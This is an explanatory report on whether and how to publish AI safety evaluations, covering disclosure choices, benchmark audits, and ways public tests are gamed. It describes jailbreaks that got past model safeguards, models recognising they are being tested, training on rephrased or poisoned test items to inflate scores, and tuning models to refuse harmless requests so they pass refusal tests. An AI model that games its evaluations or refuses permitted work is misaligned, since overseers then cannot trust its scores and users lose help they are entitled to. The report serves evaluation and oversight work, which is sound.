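# Publishing AI safety evaluations: openness, gaming and the legal standard of care

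## What a safety evaluation contains and what it means to publish one

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or does, something dangerous, or whether its safeguards work. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes, specialist companies and universities run them too. The developer then decides whether to publish only the score, the score and the method, the questions as well, or nothing. This choice affects how much outsiders can check, how easily a developer can prepare its next model for the same test, and whether a regulator or court has anything to judge the developer's conduct against.

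A hypothetical refusal test has 1,000 harmful prompts, all published. A model passes if it gives harmful answers to at most ten of them (1%). A developer sends each prompt to its new model once, as written. The model gives five harmful answers (0.5%) and passes.

A refusal test measures safeguards by showing how often the model declines requests, but it shows very little about what the model could do if it didn't decline. The AAIMES Network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), joint guidance from government AI institutes, groups refusal testing with red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break a system's defences) and excludes both from its scope, although refusal tests can run automatically.

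### The parts of an evaluation

The first part of a safety evaluation is the property it is supposed to measure. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests leading models, starts with a risk model. This is a worked-out path from a capability, such as coding, to a real harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. Evaluators then design the test around that path. If they are worried about an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should reflect that inexperience, and the institute suggests taking them from recorded conversations between such users and AI systems. In the refusal test, the property is the model's tendency to turn down harmful requests in general, and the 1,000 prompts are only a sample of those requests.

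An evaluation also contains items, which are the questions or tasks the tester gives the model, and an answer key or a grader. Some tasks are easy to score. In a "capture the flag" exercise, for example, the model either finds a string hidden on a target computer or doesn't. Open-ended answers need a judge. The AI Security Institute uses human experts, or a language model working from a rubric that experts wrote, and it calibrates the automatic grader against human scores.

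Grading matters a good deal when the counts are small. If the refusal test's grader wrongly cleared six harmful answers, the true count would be 11, and the model would have failed. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance on the website of Canada's industry department, warns that a language model used to count refusals can systematically misclassify answers in one direction, and says human reviewers should spot-check it.

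Elicitation means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can. The methods the AI Security Institute lists are prompt engineering, tuning settings such as temperature (which controls how varied the outputs are), further training on the subject of the test, breaking the safeguards, and scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools or queries it repeatedly. If testers do too little of this, they understate the danger. They can also overstate it if they refine their methods on the same tasks they later score, so the institute uses separate tasks for refining and scoring.

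Whether safeguards should be on or off during a test depends on what the test measures. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, treats reporting only results from models with safeguards already applied as a flaw, because such a model looks less dangerous than it will once somebody finds a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the safeguards). A refusal test examines the safeguards themselves, so they must stay on. Readers can't interpret either score unless they know which configuration the tester used.

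The pass mark determines whether a test result is acceptable. Developers usually set theirs in a safety framework, a document that specifies which risks the company tests for, what results trigger action and what that action is. Few of these marks are as precise as 1%. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a nonprofit has experts grade nine AI companies, found that published frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. Individual tests can still have a clear point of comparison. For one laboratory-troubleshooting test of its GPT-5.5 model, OpenAI used a baseline of 12 people with PhDs, whose 80th-percentile score was 36.4%.

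The last part of an evaluation is the output of a run, which consists of the results and the transcripts that record every prompt and answer. A result needs a statement of its uncertainty. ISED gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of scores to expect on other sets of similar questions, runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that gets 87 right may be no better. Transcripts let an outsider grade the answers again. For the refusal test, that would mean rereading the 5 answers marked harmful and, more importantly, the 995 that were not.

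NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in which the US standards agency asked for comments on a draft guide, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarises the draft's three stages: define the objectives and select benchmarks, run the evaluation, then analyse and report the results. A benchmark here is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, used to compare models.

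### Test content and test design

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues divide a benchmark into content and design. The content is the questions, the answer keys, the rule for matching an output to the key, and the procedure that turns item scores into one number. The design is the property the test is meant to measure and the evidence that scores track that property. They use this distinction to argue for keeping the content secret and making the design public. The distinction is useful whether or not one accepts that argument, because "publishing the test" can mean publishing either part.

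| Part | In the refusal test | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Property measured | Refusal of harmful requests | Test design |
| Elicitation method | Each prompt sent once, as written | Test design |
| Evidence that the test works | For example, a study comparing scores with behaviour in real use | Test design |
| Items | The 1,000 prompts | Test content |
| Answer key or grader | The rule for calling an answer harmful | Test content |
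| Pass mark | At most 1% harmful answers | Test content |
| Results | 5 harmful answers, 0.5%, pass | Output of the run |
| Transcripts | All 1,000 prompts with the model's answers | Output of the run, with the items inside it |

Some of these assignments are debatable. Truong and colleagues want to keep the matching rule and scoring thresholds private, but their case for open design lists scoring criteria among the things outsiders need to see. ISED favours more openness and asks evaluators to make clear the exact prompt and model version behind an automatic judge, or the rubric they gave human graders. Elicitation is also hard to classify, because "We tried known jailbreaks" describes a method, while the jailbreaks themselves are dangerous content. A ranking can work with a hidden pass mark, but a regulator can't enforce a limit it hasn't seen.

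Transcripts are the easiest part to misjudge. A developer that withholds its prompts and then publishes full transcripts has published its prompts.

### Degrees of publication

At the open end, the evaluator publishes everything. HELM, a benchmark suite from Stanford University, comes close. Its team releases prompts, model outputs, scoring scripts and results so anyone can repeat the work, but Truong and colleagues note that the medical version withholds some items to protect patient confidentiality.

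Many tests fall between fully public and fully private. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) sorts access to test sets into five categories: public with answers, public without answers, private but open to researchers, closed, and a remaining category that includes tests whose items keep changing. An evaluator can also publish only some of the items. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well models use software tools, released 500 tasks and held back another 500. Most models scored higher on the public half, with gaps from −0.8 to +9.6 percentage points. The paper treats such gaps as a reason to look closer, not as proof that any model had memorised the tasks. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a simulation study, uses a baseline of eight public benchmarks, three partly public and two private, which is meant to resemble the field in 2024–2025.

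The next degree of openness is to publish the method and results but withhold the test items. For hazardous subjects, where the question-and-answer pairs might explain how to make a weapon, ISED recommends that evaluators describe how they built and validated the dataset and add enough metadata, possibly with synthetic examples, for readers to judge the result. Readers can do this only if the score stays linked to the method that produced it. *EvalCards* (2025) finds that the model card, a long-standing template for documenting AI models, does not prescribe how to link each tested capability to its benchmark, prompts and metric settings, and has no dedicated structure for safety evaluations.

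If only the results of the refusal test were published, readers would learn "0.5%, pass" but not how hard the prompts were or how strict the grader was. Scores alone are still useful for following a trend. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* describes OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub, where the company posts figures such as hallucination rates on an ongoing basis. OpenAI also includes these evaluations in the longer documents it issues at launch.

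An evaluator can also disclose to selected bodies, and can combine this with any of the other degrees of disclosure. ISED distinguishes the general public, trusted parties such as governments and oversight bodies, and the model's developer, who may need every detail of a vulnerability to fix it. An evaluator could send a working jailbreak securely to the developer or a government institute and give the public a high-level description. *STREAM (ChemBio)* allows third-party attestation when a developer reasonably believes that revealing some detail would be against the public interest. Relying on the third party's word gives the public less assurance than checking would, but more than relying on the developer's word.

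The lowest degree of disclosure is to publish nothing. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 comparison lists dangerous-capability tests in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as "Not Mentioned" for DeepSeek V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max and Mistral Large 3. A reader cannot tell a company that never tested from one that tested and didn't publish the results. Statutes in force or forthcoming in California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish at least summaries of their risk assessments, so publishing nothing is becoming harder to do lawfully.

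Developers can also choose which runs to report. The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers whether anyone ran the evaluation on earlier versions of the model without reporting those runs. Suppose the developer in the refusal test had tried four versions and reported only the one with 5 harmful answers. Even with full details of that run, the report would have omitted the other three.

### Who runs evaluations and what they release

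Developers do much of the testing themselves and publish the results in system cards, long documents that accompany a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) has sections on biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities, and on safeguards and threat models. It separately lists the tests that bear on the company's "High" and "Critical" biological thresholds. Cards can include unfavorable results. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi quotes passages in which OpenAI reports regressions in jailbreak resistance and more signs than in the previous model of evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Developers occasionally test one another's models. In August 2025, OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic published the results of running their internal safety tests on each other's released models.

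Government institutes tend to release findings. The AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, and that the institute's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem. The institute could not verify the final configuration, so its published finding describes a version of the safeguards that OpenAI says it has since replaced. Its American counterpart, a centre within NIST, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in the same month and published its findings. In July 2026 NIST also began a programme that supplies common metrics and scoring but keeps the test data from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.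 The programme's first subjects are quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, so it is more a template for safety testing than an example of it.

Developers often publish outside evaluators' findings in their own reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has a section on an alignment evaluation by Apollo Research and another on an evaluation by the British institute. Other outside evaluators publish their results themselves. Scale AI, which runs the SEAL leaderboards, releases rankings and a description of its methods but keeps the test sets private. Truong and colleagues point to a conflict of interest, because Scale also supplies training data to clients, and patterns from that data may overlap with the tests. ISED wants evaluators to disclose such relationships along with their results.

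Academics usually publish the most about their evaluations. The HELM team documents 42 scenarios and seven metrics and publishes the inputs, outputs, scoring code and known limitations. The Future of Life Institute used two of the HELM benchmarks when it graded companies in 2026, so a company's results on these open tests can affect its grade.

### Why publication bears on gaming and on the law

Gaming means raising a score without improving the property the test is meant to measure. A developer could train its model to refuse the 1,000 published prompts, and the model would pass while still answering the same requests when they are reworded. This can also happen without bad intent if published prompts end up in the training data, which is one form of contamination. The score then no longer shows how the model handles requests it hasn't seen.

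The standard of care is the level of caution the law expects of a party in the defendant's position, and negligence is liability for harm caused by falling short of it. Families have already brought wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and Google over their chatbots, and a court hearing such a case needs some measure of what a careful developer would have done. A published test with a published pass mark could be one such measure, since the court can ask whether the developer ran the test, what the model scored, and whether 1% was a sensible limit.

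## Choosing which parts to publish and who may see them

An evaluator can decide separately whether to publish each part of a test, because a reason for publishing one part may not apply to another. Outsiders use published material to repeat a test, find mistakes in it, compare developers, and decide whether to buy or regulate a model. The best-documented case comes from coding, where OpenAI examined two public benchmarks in 2026 and abandoned both.

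### What outsiders found in two public coding tests

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The model reads a description of a software fault and writes a fix, and automatic tests that the model can't see check whether the fix works. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024, after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of the benchmark, in which at least six software engineers examined each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a detail that was not in the description, such as a particular function name, so correct fixes failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features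 that were not in the description.

The 59.4% applies only to those 138 problems, which OpenAI chose because models tended to fail them. The engineers didn't review the other 362. If all 362 were sound, 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems would be faulty, or 16.4%, but the true share could be higher.

OpenAI also checked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement for some problems. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, which account for up to 6.2 percentage points on the 500-problem test. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

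OpenAI withdrew that recommendation within months, after estimating that "about 30%" of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. The best pass rate on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the tasks as suspect. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken (27.4% of the 731), while engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%).

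The 80.3% score amounts to 587 passes, but even the lower count of broken tasks leaves only 531 sound ones, so at least 56 passes were on broken tasks. Some broken tasks are too easy because their tests accept an incomplete fix. On others, the model may have guessed the unstated detail or seen it in training.

OpenAI and others could audit SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had released, because its tasks and reference solutions were public. A forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, describes one person's audit of the full set, which estimated that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories. Public tasks also made it easier to compare models.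 *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, describes running every model on the public set with the same setup, so that differences in the companies' own methods don't affect the ranking.

Openness did not ensure that flaws in the benchmarks were exposed or fixed quickly. SWE-bench Verified was a standard measure for 18 months before OpenAI published its audit, and the person who audited SWE-bench Pro reported its flaws to the maintainers and got no reply. Secrecy would not have prevented all the contamination either, because the coding problems and their fixes came from public code that developers use for training.

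### What carries over to safety tests

The kinds of fault carry over to safety evaluations, but the percentages don't, because these were coding tests built from other people's software projects. OpenAI also uses capability results in deployment and safety decisions under its Preparedness Framework, so a bad coding benchmark can distort those decisions directly.

In a safety test, the direction of an error matters more than its size. A coding test that rejects correct answers makes a model look less capable than it is, and when a test of hacking ability has the same fault, the model also looks safer than it is.

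Faulty items can also make a model look safer than it is in a refusal test. Suppose reviewers found that 300 of the 1,000 prompts in the running example were so innocuous that no answer could count as harmful. A model with eight harmful answers would have passed with a rate of 0.8%, but its rate over the 700 working prompts is 1.1%, so it fails. The model with five harmful answers still passes, at 0.7%. Outsiders could not make this correction without seeing the prompts.

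Safety tests are harder to audit than coding tests, though. A programmer can prove that a coding test is faulty by showing that it rejects a correct solution. Deciding whether an answer about a pathogen is dangerous takes expert judgement, which far fewer people are qualified to make. Publishing a biological test openly would add some useful reviewers, but most of the people who could then read it wouldn't be able to review it.

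Comparing models requires either shared test items or one evaluator who tests every model. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) reports the share of harmful queries in the company's own refusal dataset that the model answered. It also reports that the model refused far more of them once its instructions included the refusal policy. These results help readers judge the safeguard, but they can't show whether Grok 4 refuses more than a competitor's model that faced different prompts.

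Regulators and customers usually need less information than auditors do. A hospital choosing a model needs to know which version the evaluator tested, with which safeguards, and what counted as a pass, but it doesn't need the 1,000 prompts.

### Reasons to withhold, and how far each one reaches

In guidance hosted by ISED, the Canadian AI Safety Institute asks evaluators to maximise transparency by default. They should publish at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits and uncertainty of the result, and any conflict of interest. They may withhold safety-critical datasets, findings that would help attackers, and items that could end up in training data, but may still share this material with trusted bodies or the developer. The institute also asks that disclosure be proportionate to the system's risk.

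This requires whoever wants to withhold something to justify doing so, which seems right. It doesn't settle how much to withhold, and the usual reasons for secrecy justify withholding less of a test than developers might like.

The clearest reason to withhold test items, answer keys and transcripts is that they may contain dangerous content. A biological, chemical or cyber test may include working instructions, and a would-be attacker may be able to use its answer key to correct mistakes. This is a much weaker reason to hide the number of questions, how experts checked them or how the model scored. A malicious reader can use scores to choose a model, but publishing only whether the model crossed a danger threshold removes most of that help.

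The case for delaying publication of attack methods is stronger than the case for keeping them secret permanently. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests safeguards, reports that its testers got past all of GPT-5's real-time safeguards and told OpenAI, which dealt with the weakness before release. FAR.AI disclosed the bypass without explaining how to repeat it, and promised more detail after a disclosure period. A method may still be dangerous after one model is fixed, however, because it may also work on other companies' models.

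An evaluator can publish a severity rating. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a scale for jailbreaks that enable cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* lists its four components: how much capability the attacker gains, how widely the method applies, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. Each is scored from zero to three. A zero for capability gain means that the attacker could do as well with existing tools, not that the jailbreak is harmless. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the scale before then.

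Companies also cite trade secrets and the risk of helping competitors as reasons not to publish. These concerns can justify withholding the software and prompts a company uses to get the best out of its model, but hardly the score. A developer can even show that its method is strong without revealing it, by running the same model on the same tasks with the best public tools and publishing both scores. If the private method scores lower, the company's safety test probably understated the danger. A later section covers fear of lawsuits, which is a separate motive.

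The last reason is that a published test loses value as developers train on it, deliberately or not. Here the Canadian guidance goes further than its default suggests, saying that evaluators must withhold a large proportion of the items to reduce the risk substantially, because a developer can generate new training material from even a released portion. It doesn't specify the exact amount. This is a reason to withhold items and answer keys, but not to hide what the test measures or how well it works.

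### Whether sharing capability results reduces risk

A broader objection to publishing tests of what models can do is that the information may speed up the development of dangerous systems. In 2023 Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, argued that sharing such information lowers the risk overall. The centre's evaluation team had just described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude without releasing transcripts, and he thought the team should eventually release considerably more.

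Christiano reasoned that developers who underestimate their models will protect them too little. How well a company should guard a model against theft, for instance, depends on what a thief could do with it. Governments also respond to demonstrated capabilities, and even a cautious company can go wrong if it mistakenly believes that its model can't recognise a test. He accepted that publication might attract investment and give researchers ideas. But he guessed that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harms, mainly because developers already know roughly what their systems can do, so publication mostly informs everyone else.

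Critics of public capability tests accept much of this but object that a test meant to detect a dangerous skill could help developers produce it. With a reusable, automatically scored test, a laboratory can check whether each change to its model raised the score, keep the changes that did and discard the rest. These critics would therefore deny developers access to the test itself.

Christiano called his estimate a wild guess, and no measurement supports it. The critics lack a clean measurement too. The score on SWE-bench Pro rose 57 percentage points in eight months, as one would expect if laboratories were aiming at the test, but general progress and leaked solutions would also raise it. Still, most of the disagreement goes away if evaluators publish results without the test items. An evaluator can report that a model completed a long cyberattack, and describe the attack in outline, without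 releasing a runnable copy of the exercise. This serves Christiano's purpose and prevents laboratories from repeatedly scoring their models on the exercise.

The target problem is also less serious for refusal tests, because society wants laboratories to make their models refuse harmful requests, as long as the improvement extends beyond the published prompts.

### Results before and after safeguards

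In their FAR.AI paper *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues ask developers to test each model before and after applying safeguards, and to report both results. The test before safeguards uses a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and estimates what an attacker could do after jailbreaking the model, stealing it or training it further to remove its refusals. The test after safeguards estimates what the released model will do for an ordinary user. Both estimates are minimums, since testers may miss a better way to prompt or attack the model.

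The paper works through four combinations. "Open weights" in the table means that anyone can download the model and modify it.

| Before safeguards | After safeguards | What follows for release |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability | Refuses consistently | Online access and open weights are both likely to be safe |
| No dangerous capability | Often complies | Release may be safe, but the safeguards need work before a stronger model arrives |
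| Dangerous capability | Refuses consistently | Restricted online access may be safe; open weights are not, and the company must guard against theft |
| Dangerous capability | Often complies | No release until the safeguards are stronger |

If a developer publishes only the second column, readers cannot tell the first row from the third. The running example has this problem because a refusal test covers only that column.

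Bowen and colleagues tried the idea on four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions from a public dataset, WMDP-Chem. Models almost never refuse these questions because they are mild. To measure compliance, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o complied with half of the unsafe requests, and the other three models each complied with 10–15%.

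If the danger threshold is 60% accuracy, o1 and GPT-4o both exceed it, but only GPT-4o also has weak refusals. A test of knowledge alone would not have distinguished them. At a threshold of 80%, all four models would be acceptable to release, so the conclusion depends heavily on a threshold the paper uses for illustration. The sample of 39 is also small. Five compliant answers out of 39 is 13%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 27%. GPT-4o's interval, about 36% to 66%, is clearly separate from that, but the data don't establish the order of the other three models.

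The paper argues that a company that has never measured its models' refusals won't know whether they will hold once a more capable model makes them necessary. This answers the objection that a company needn't test refusals if its model can't help to make a weapon, which is a fair point about a single release decision. Another objection is that a version built without refusals would be worth stealing. The paper proposes restricting access to that version, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

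Under the proposal, the public would at least learn whether the model crossed each danger threshold. Where publishing more detail would be risky, a government institute would receive the full methods and results and write a public summary. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, FAR.AI's shorter statement of the proposal, also requires tests of how well the safeguards withstand attack. The refusal test doesn't measure that either, because it sends each prompt only once, as written.

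Few companies met this standard in early 2025. OpenAI's report on o1 gave detailed results for the model both before and after safeguards were added, while Anthropic focused on the model before safeguards and Google on the model after them. Outside evaluators mostly tested the finished product, possibly because companies didn't give them access to anything else.

### The US framework for cyber evaluations

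The United States has gone much further towards secrecy. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified benchmarking process that measures a model's ability in cyber operations and sets the level at which it becomes a "covered frontier model" (DLA Piper, 2026). The order also created a voluntary framework under which developers can give agencies access to such models for 30 days before a wider release (DLA Piper, 2026). The National Security Agency runs the benchmarking, and companies can't opt out of it (Breaking Defense, 2026). Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this with the EU AI Act, whose criteria for sorting systems by risk are public.

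The benchmark is classified by order, while the framework is a set of rules that the White House has chosen not to release. The administration finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or say that one took place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because its chief executive, Sam Altman, said so.

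There is a good argument for classifying the benchmark. Detailed tests of offensive hacking could help attackers judge and improve their own systems, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out. The same article says that full confidentiality prevents customers from learning which tests the government ran, what counted as a pass or how two models compare.

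Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August asking for a public framework. They asked which agencies decide, whether independent experts take part and how a developer can appeal, and offered to receive sensitive material in a classified annex. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right later asked for the framework's release.

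Another complaint is about competition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly reviewed a draft and sent joint comments. Stan (2026) objects in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that know the rules are the big ones, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies over the matter, as Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The two sides reached an agreement in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

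Concern about attackers justifies withholding the test items, but not the appeal procedure or the list of agencies involved. The case for withholding the threshold is less clear, though a developer who knew it precisely could stop just short of it. The senators' division into a public document and a classified annex would resolve most of these questions.

Six companies signed a separate White House accord on 29 September. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that under it they agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, but PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes that they don't have to publish what the auditors find.

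### Deciding part by part

An evaluator can take the parts of a test one at a time and ask three questions about each, in this order.

1. Could this part help somebody cause serious harm, alone or together with what is already public? If so, it goes only to vetted people at a trusted body, and the developer gets whatever it needs to repair its model.
2. Would seeing this part let a developer prepare for the test? If so, publish a sample and keep the rest from the developer as well as the public.
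3. Does it contain personal data or a genuine trade secret? If so, remove that and publish the remainder.

If the answer to all three is no, the evaluator should publish the part in full.

An evaluator that withholds material should publish a substitute, such as a description or a severity rating, and name the body that has seen the original. Transcripts should be the last material published, because they contain the test questions.

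The table applies this to three tests that an outside evaluator runs on a company's model. The biological test contains questions whose answers include hazardous laboratory steps. The jailbreak test consists of attempts to defeat the model's safeguards, and the bias test checks whether the model treats otherwise identical people differently. A company that runs its own test already has everything, so the last column wouldn't apply.

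| Test and part | Public | Trusted bodies | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biological:** property and evidence | Type of harm, number of questions, how experts checked them | Full risk model and validation study | Same as the public |
| Elicitation | Tools, number of attempts, safeguards on or off | All settings | All settings |
| Items and answer key | Invented examples on harmless subjects | Everything, for vetted reviewers | Nothing |
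| Pass mark and results | Whether the model crossed the limit, before and after safeguards | Exact limit and scores by topic | Exact limit and scores by broad topic |
| Transcripts | Nothing | Everything | Nothing that reveals a question |
| **Jailbreak:** property and evidence | Harms covered, attacker's assumed skill, hours spent | Everything | Everything |
| Elicitation (the attacks) | Severity rating now, general type of attack after a fix | Working attacks | Working attacks, at once and securely |
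| Items and grader | Grading rules and some harmless sample prompts | Everything | Prompts that succeeded; the rest stay back for a retest |
| Pass mark and results | Limit now; success rates before and after the fix, once it is in place | Everything, at once | Everything, at once |
| Transcripts | Edited extracts after a fix | Everything | Successful attacks |
| **Bias:** property and evidence | Everything | Everything | Everything |
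| Elicitation | Everything | Everything | Everything |
| Items and grader | Grading rules and a sample of items | Everything | Same as the public |
| Pass mark and results | Limit, and results for each group with their uncertainty | Everything | Same as the public |
| Transcripts | Those for published items, without personal data | Everything | Same as the public |

Some of these entries depend on the details of the test. A biological test written like WMDP-Chem, with fairly benign questions about related knowledge, could be released much more openly, although developers could then train on it. Evaluators who expect to publish should consider writing such questions from the start.

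The jailbreak entries assume that the developer fixes the problem. In case it can't or won't, the evaluator should set a date in advance for telling the public that the weakness remains, how severe it is and which models it affects. The working attack would stay with the trusted bodies.

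## How public tests are gamed

A developer can game a public test on purpose, by accident, or through ordinary engineering that nobody involved would call cheating. Most measurements of these effects come from tests of coding, mathematics and chat quality, and only a few come from safety tests.

### Test items in the training data

Published tests can end up in training data because developers train language models on text from the web. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training models with people's judgements of their answers, describes this as the most common route to contamination. Test questions also get in when people paste them into chatbots and a developer later trains on the conversations. The textbook lists WildChat, a collection of user conversations, as one dataset that overlaps with safety evaluations. Some safety scores could therefore be too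 good, though the overlap doesn't show by how much.

A model trained on the 1,000 prompts in the refusal test would probably learn little from them alone, because they don't include refusals. It would learn far more from a page that prints each prompt next to a refusal, as the published transcripts of a well-behaved model do.

A developer that unknowingly trains a model on test items can end up with the same score as one that does so deliberately. The figures people usually cite are for capability tests. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) mentions an audit in which GPT-4 correctly inferred masked answers from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, 57% of the time. That is well above chance and suggests that the model had been trained on the exam.

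### Training on close imitations

A developer can remove every exact copy of a test from its training data and still train on near copies. The textbook's example is a mathematics problem with the same words and different numbers. For the refusal test, near copies would be reworded or translated versions of the prompts. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which training on rephrased test items raised a 13-billion-parameter model's score on the test to GPT-4's level.

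Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, trained small Qwen and Gemma models on data that resembled benchmark questions to different degrees. They used three benchmarks, which were MMLU, FalseReject (which checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless questions) and a test of judging the tone of tweets. Two of their five training methods used ordinary training sets. The other three used the test items themselves, rewritten items, and rewritten items with those most similar to the originals removed. Scores rose in all 30 combinations of benchmark, model family and method.

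The paper studies data that somebody has tampered with, and the researchers also altered some of the tests, so the size of those gains doesn't carry over to ordinary training. But the paper shows that a developer can filter out the closest matches and still get a higher score, including on a benchmark about refusals.

The clearest measurement of a model improving on a test but little elsewhere comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by visitors' votes. Visitors type a prompt and choose the better of two unnamed models' answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a model on the same total amount of data but varied the share that came from the Arena. Raising that share from nothing to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. It did little to improve the model's performance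 on the other tasks they checked.

Some developers deliberately rewrite test items for training, but others get the same benefit without intending to. A developer might download a dataset that someone else built to raise scores on a particular benchmark. It might also ask a language model to write thousands of harmful prompts for safety training, and get back variations on published prompts that were in the model's training data. Companies whose models appear on Chatbot Arena receive visitors' prompts because their models have to answer them. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the site's data.

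### Refusals tuned to the test's wording

Suppose the developer in the running example gets 12 harmful answers and fails. Its safety team looks up the 12 prompts, trains the model to refuse them, and runs the test again. This time the model gives two harmful answers and passes at 0.2%. If the test prompts were a fair sample of the harmful requests users might make, and the training taught the model nothing more general, about 1.2% of other harmful requests still succeed.

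A team can game a public test without bad intent. It only has to use the same prompts to find faults and to measure whether it has removed them, which most engineers would call fixing a bug.

A cruder form of tuning is to make the model refuse more requests of every kind. The refusal test contains only harmful prompts, so a model that refused every request would score a perfect 0%. A developer under pressure to pass could make its model refuse some harmless requests too without hurting the published score, although users would notice. FalseReject and similar benchmarks measure how often models do this.

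*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten safety classifiers, which are models that developers place in front of a chatbot to block harmful requests. Each classifier judged 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones that Young wrote for the study. The best classifier on the public prompts, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, got 91.0% of them right but only 33.8% of the new ones. An IBM classifier started much lower but fell much less, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

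The two sets of prompts differ in makeup and difficulty. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones, so a classifier could do well on the public set by letting most prompts through. That explains little of the fall in Qwen3Guard's score, since the paper's totals imply that it also caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts. A bigger problem is that Young wrote the new prompts to be harder to recognise as harmful, so even a classifier that had never seen a public prompt would probably have done worse on the new ones. With only 145 items, the new scores also have a margin of error of about eight points either way.

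Young accepts that the gap doesn't prove contamination. The result supports the narrower conclusion that a high score on well-known harmful prompts was a poor guide to how these classifiers handled unfamiliar ones, which is still useful for a buyer to know.

### Choosing favourable settings

A tester has to decide how to word the instructions around each prompt, how many attempts to allow, which grader to use and which items to count. Each of these choices can change the score.

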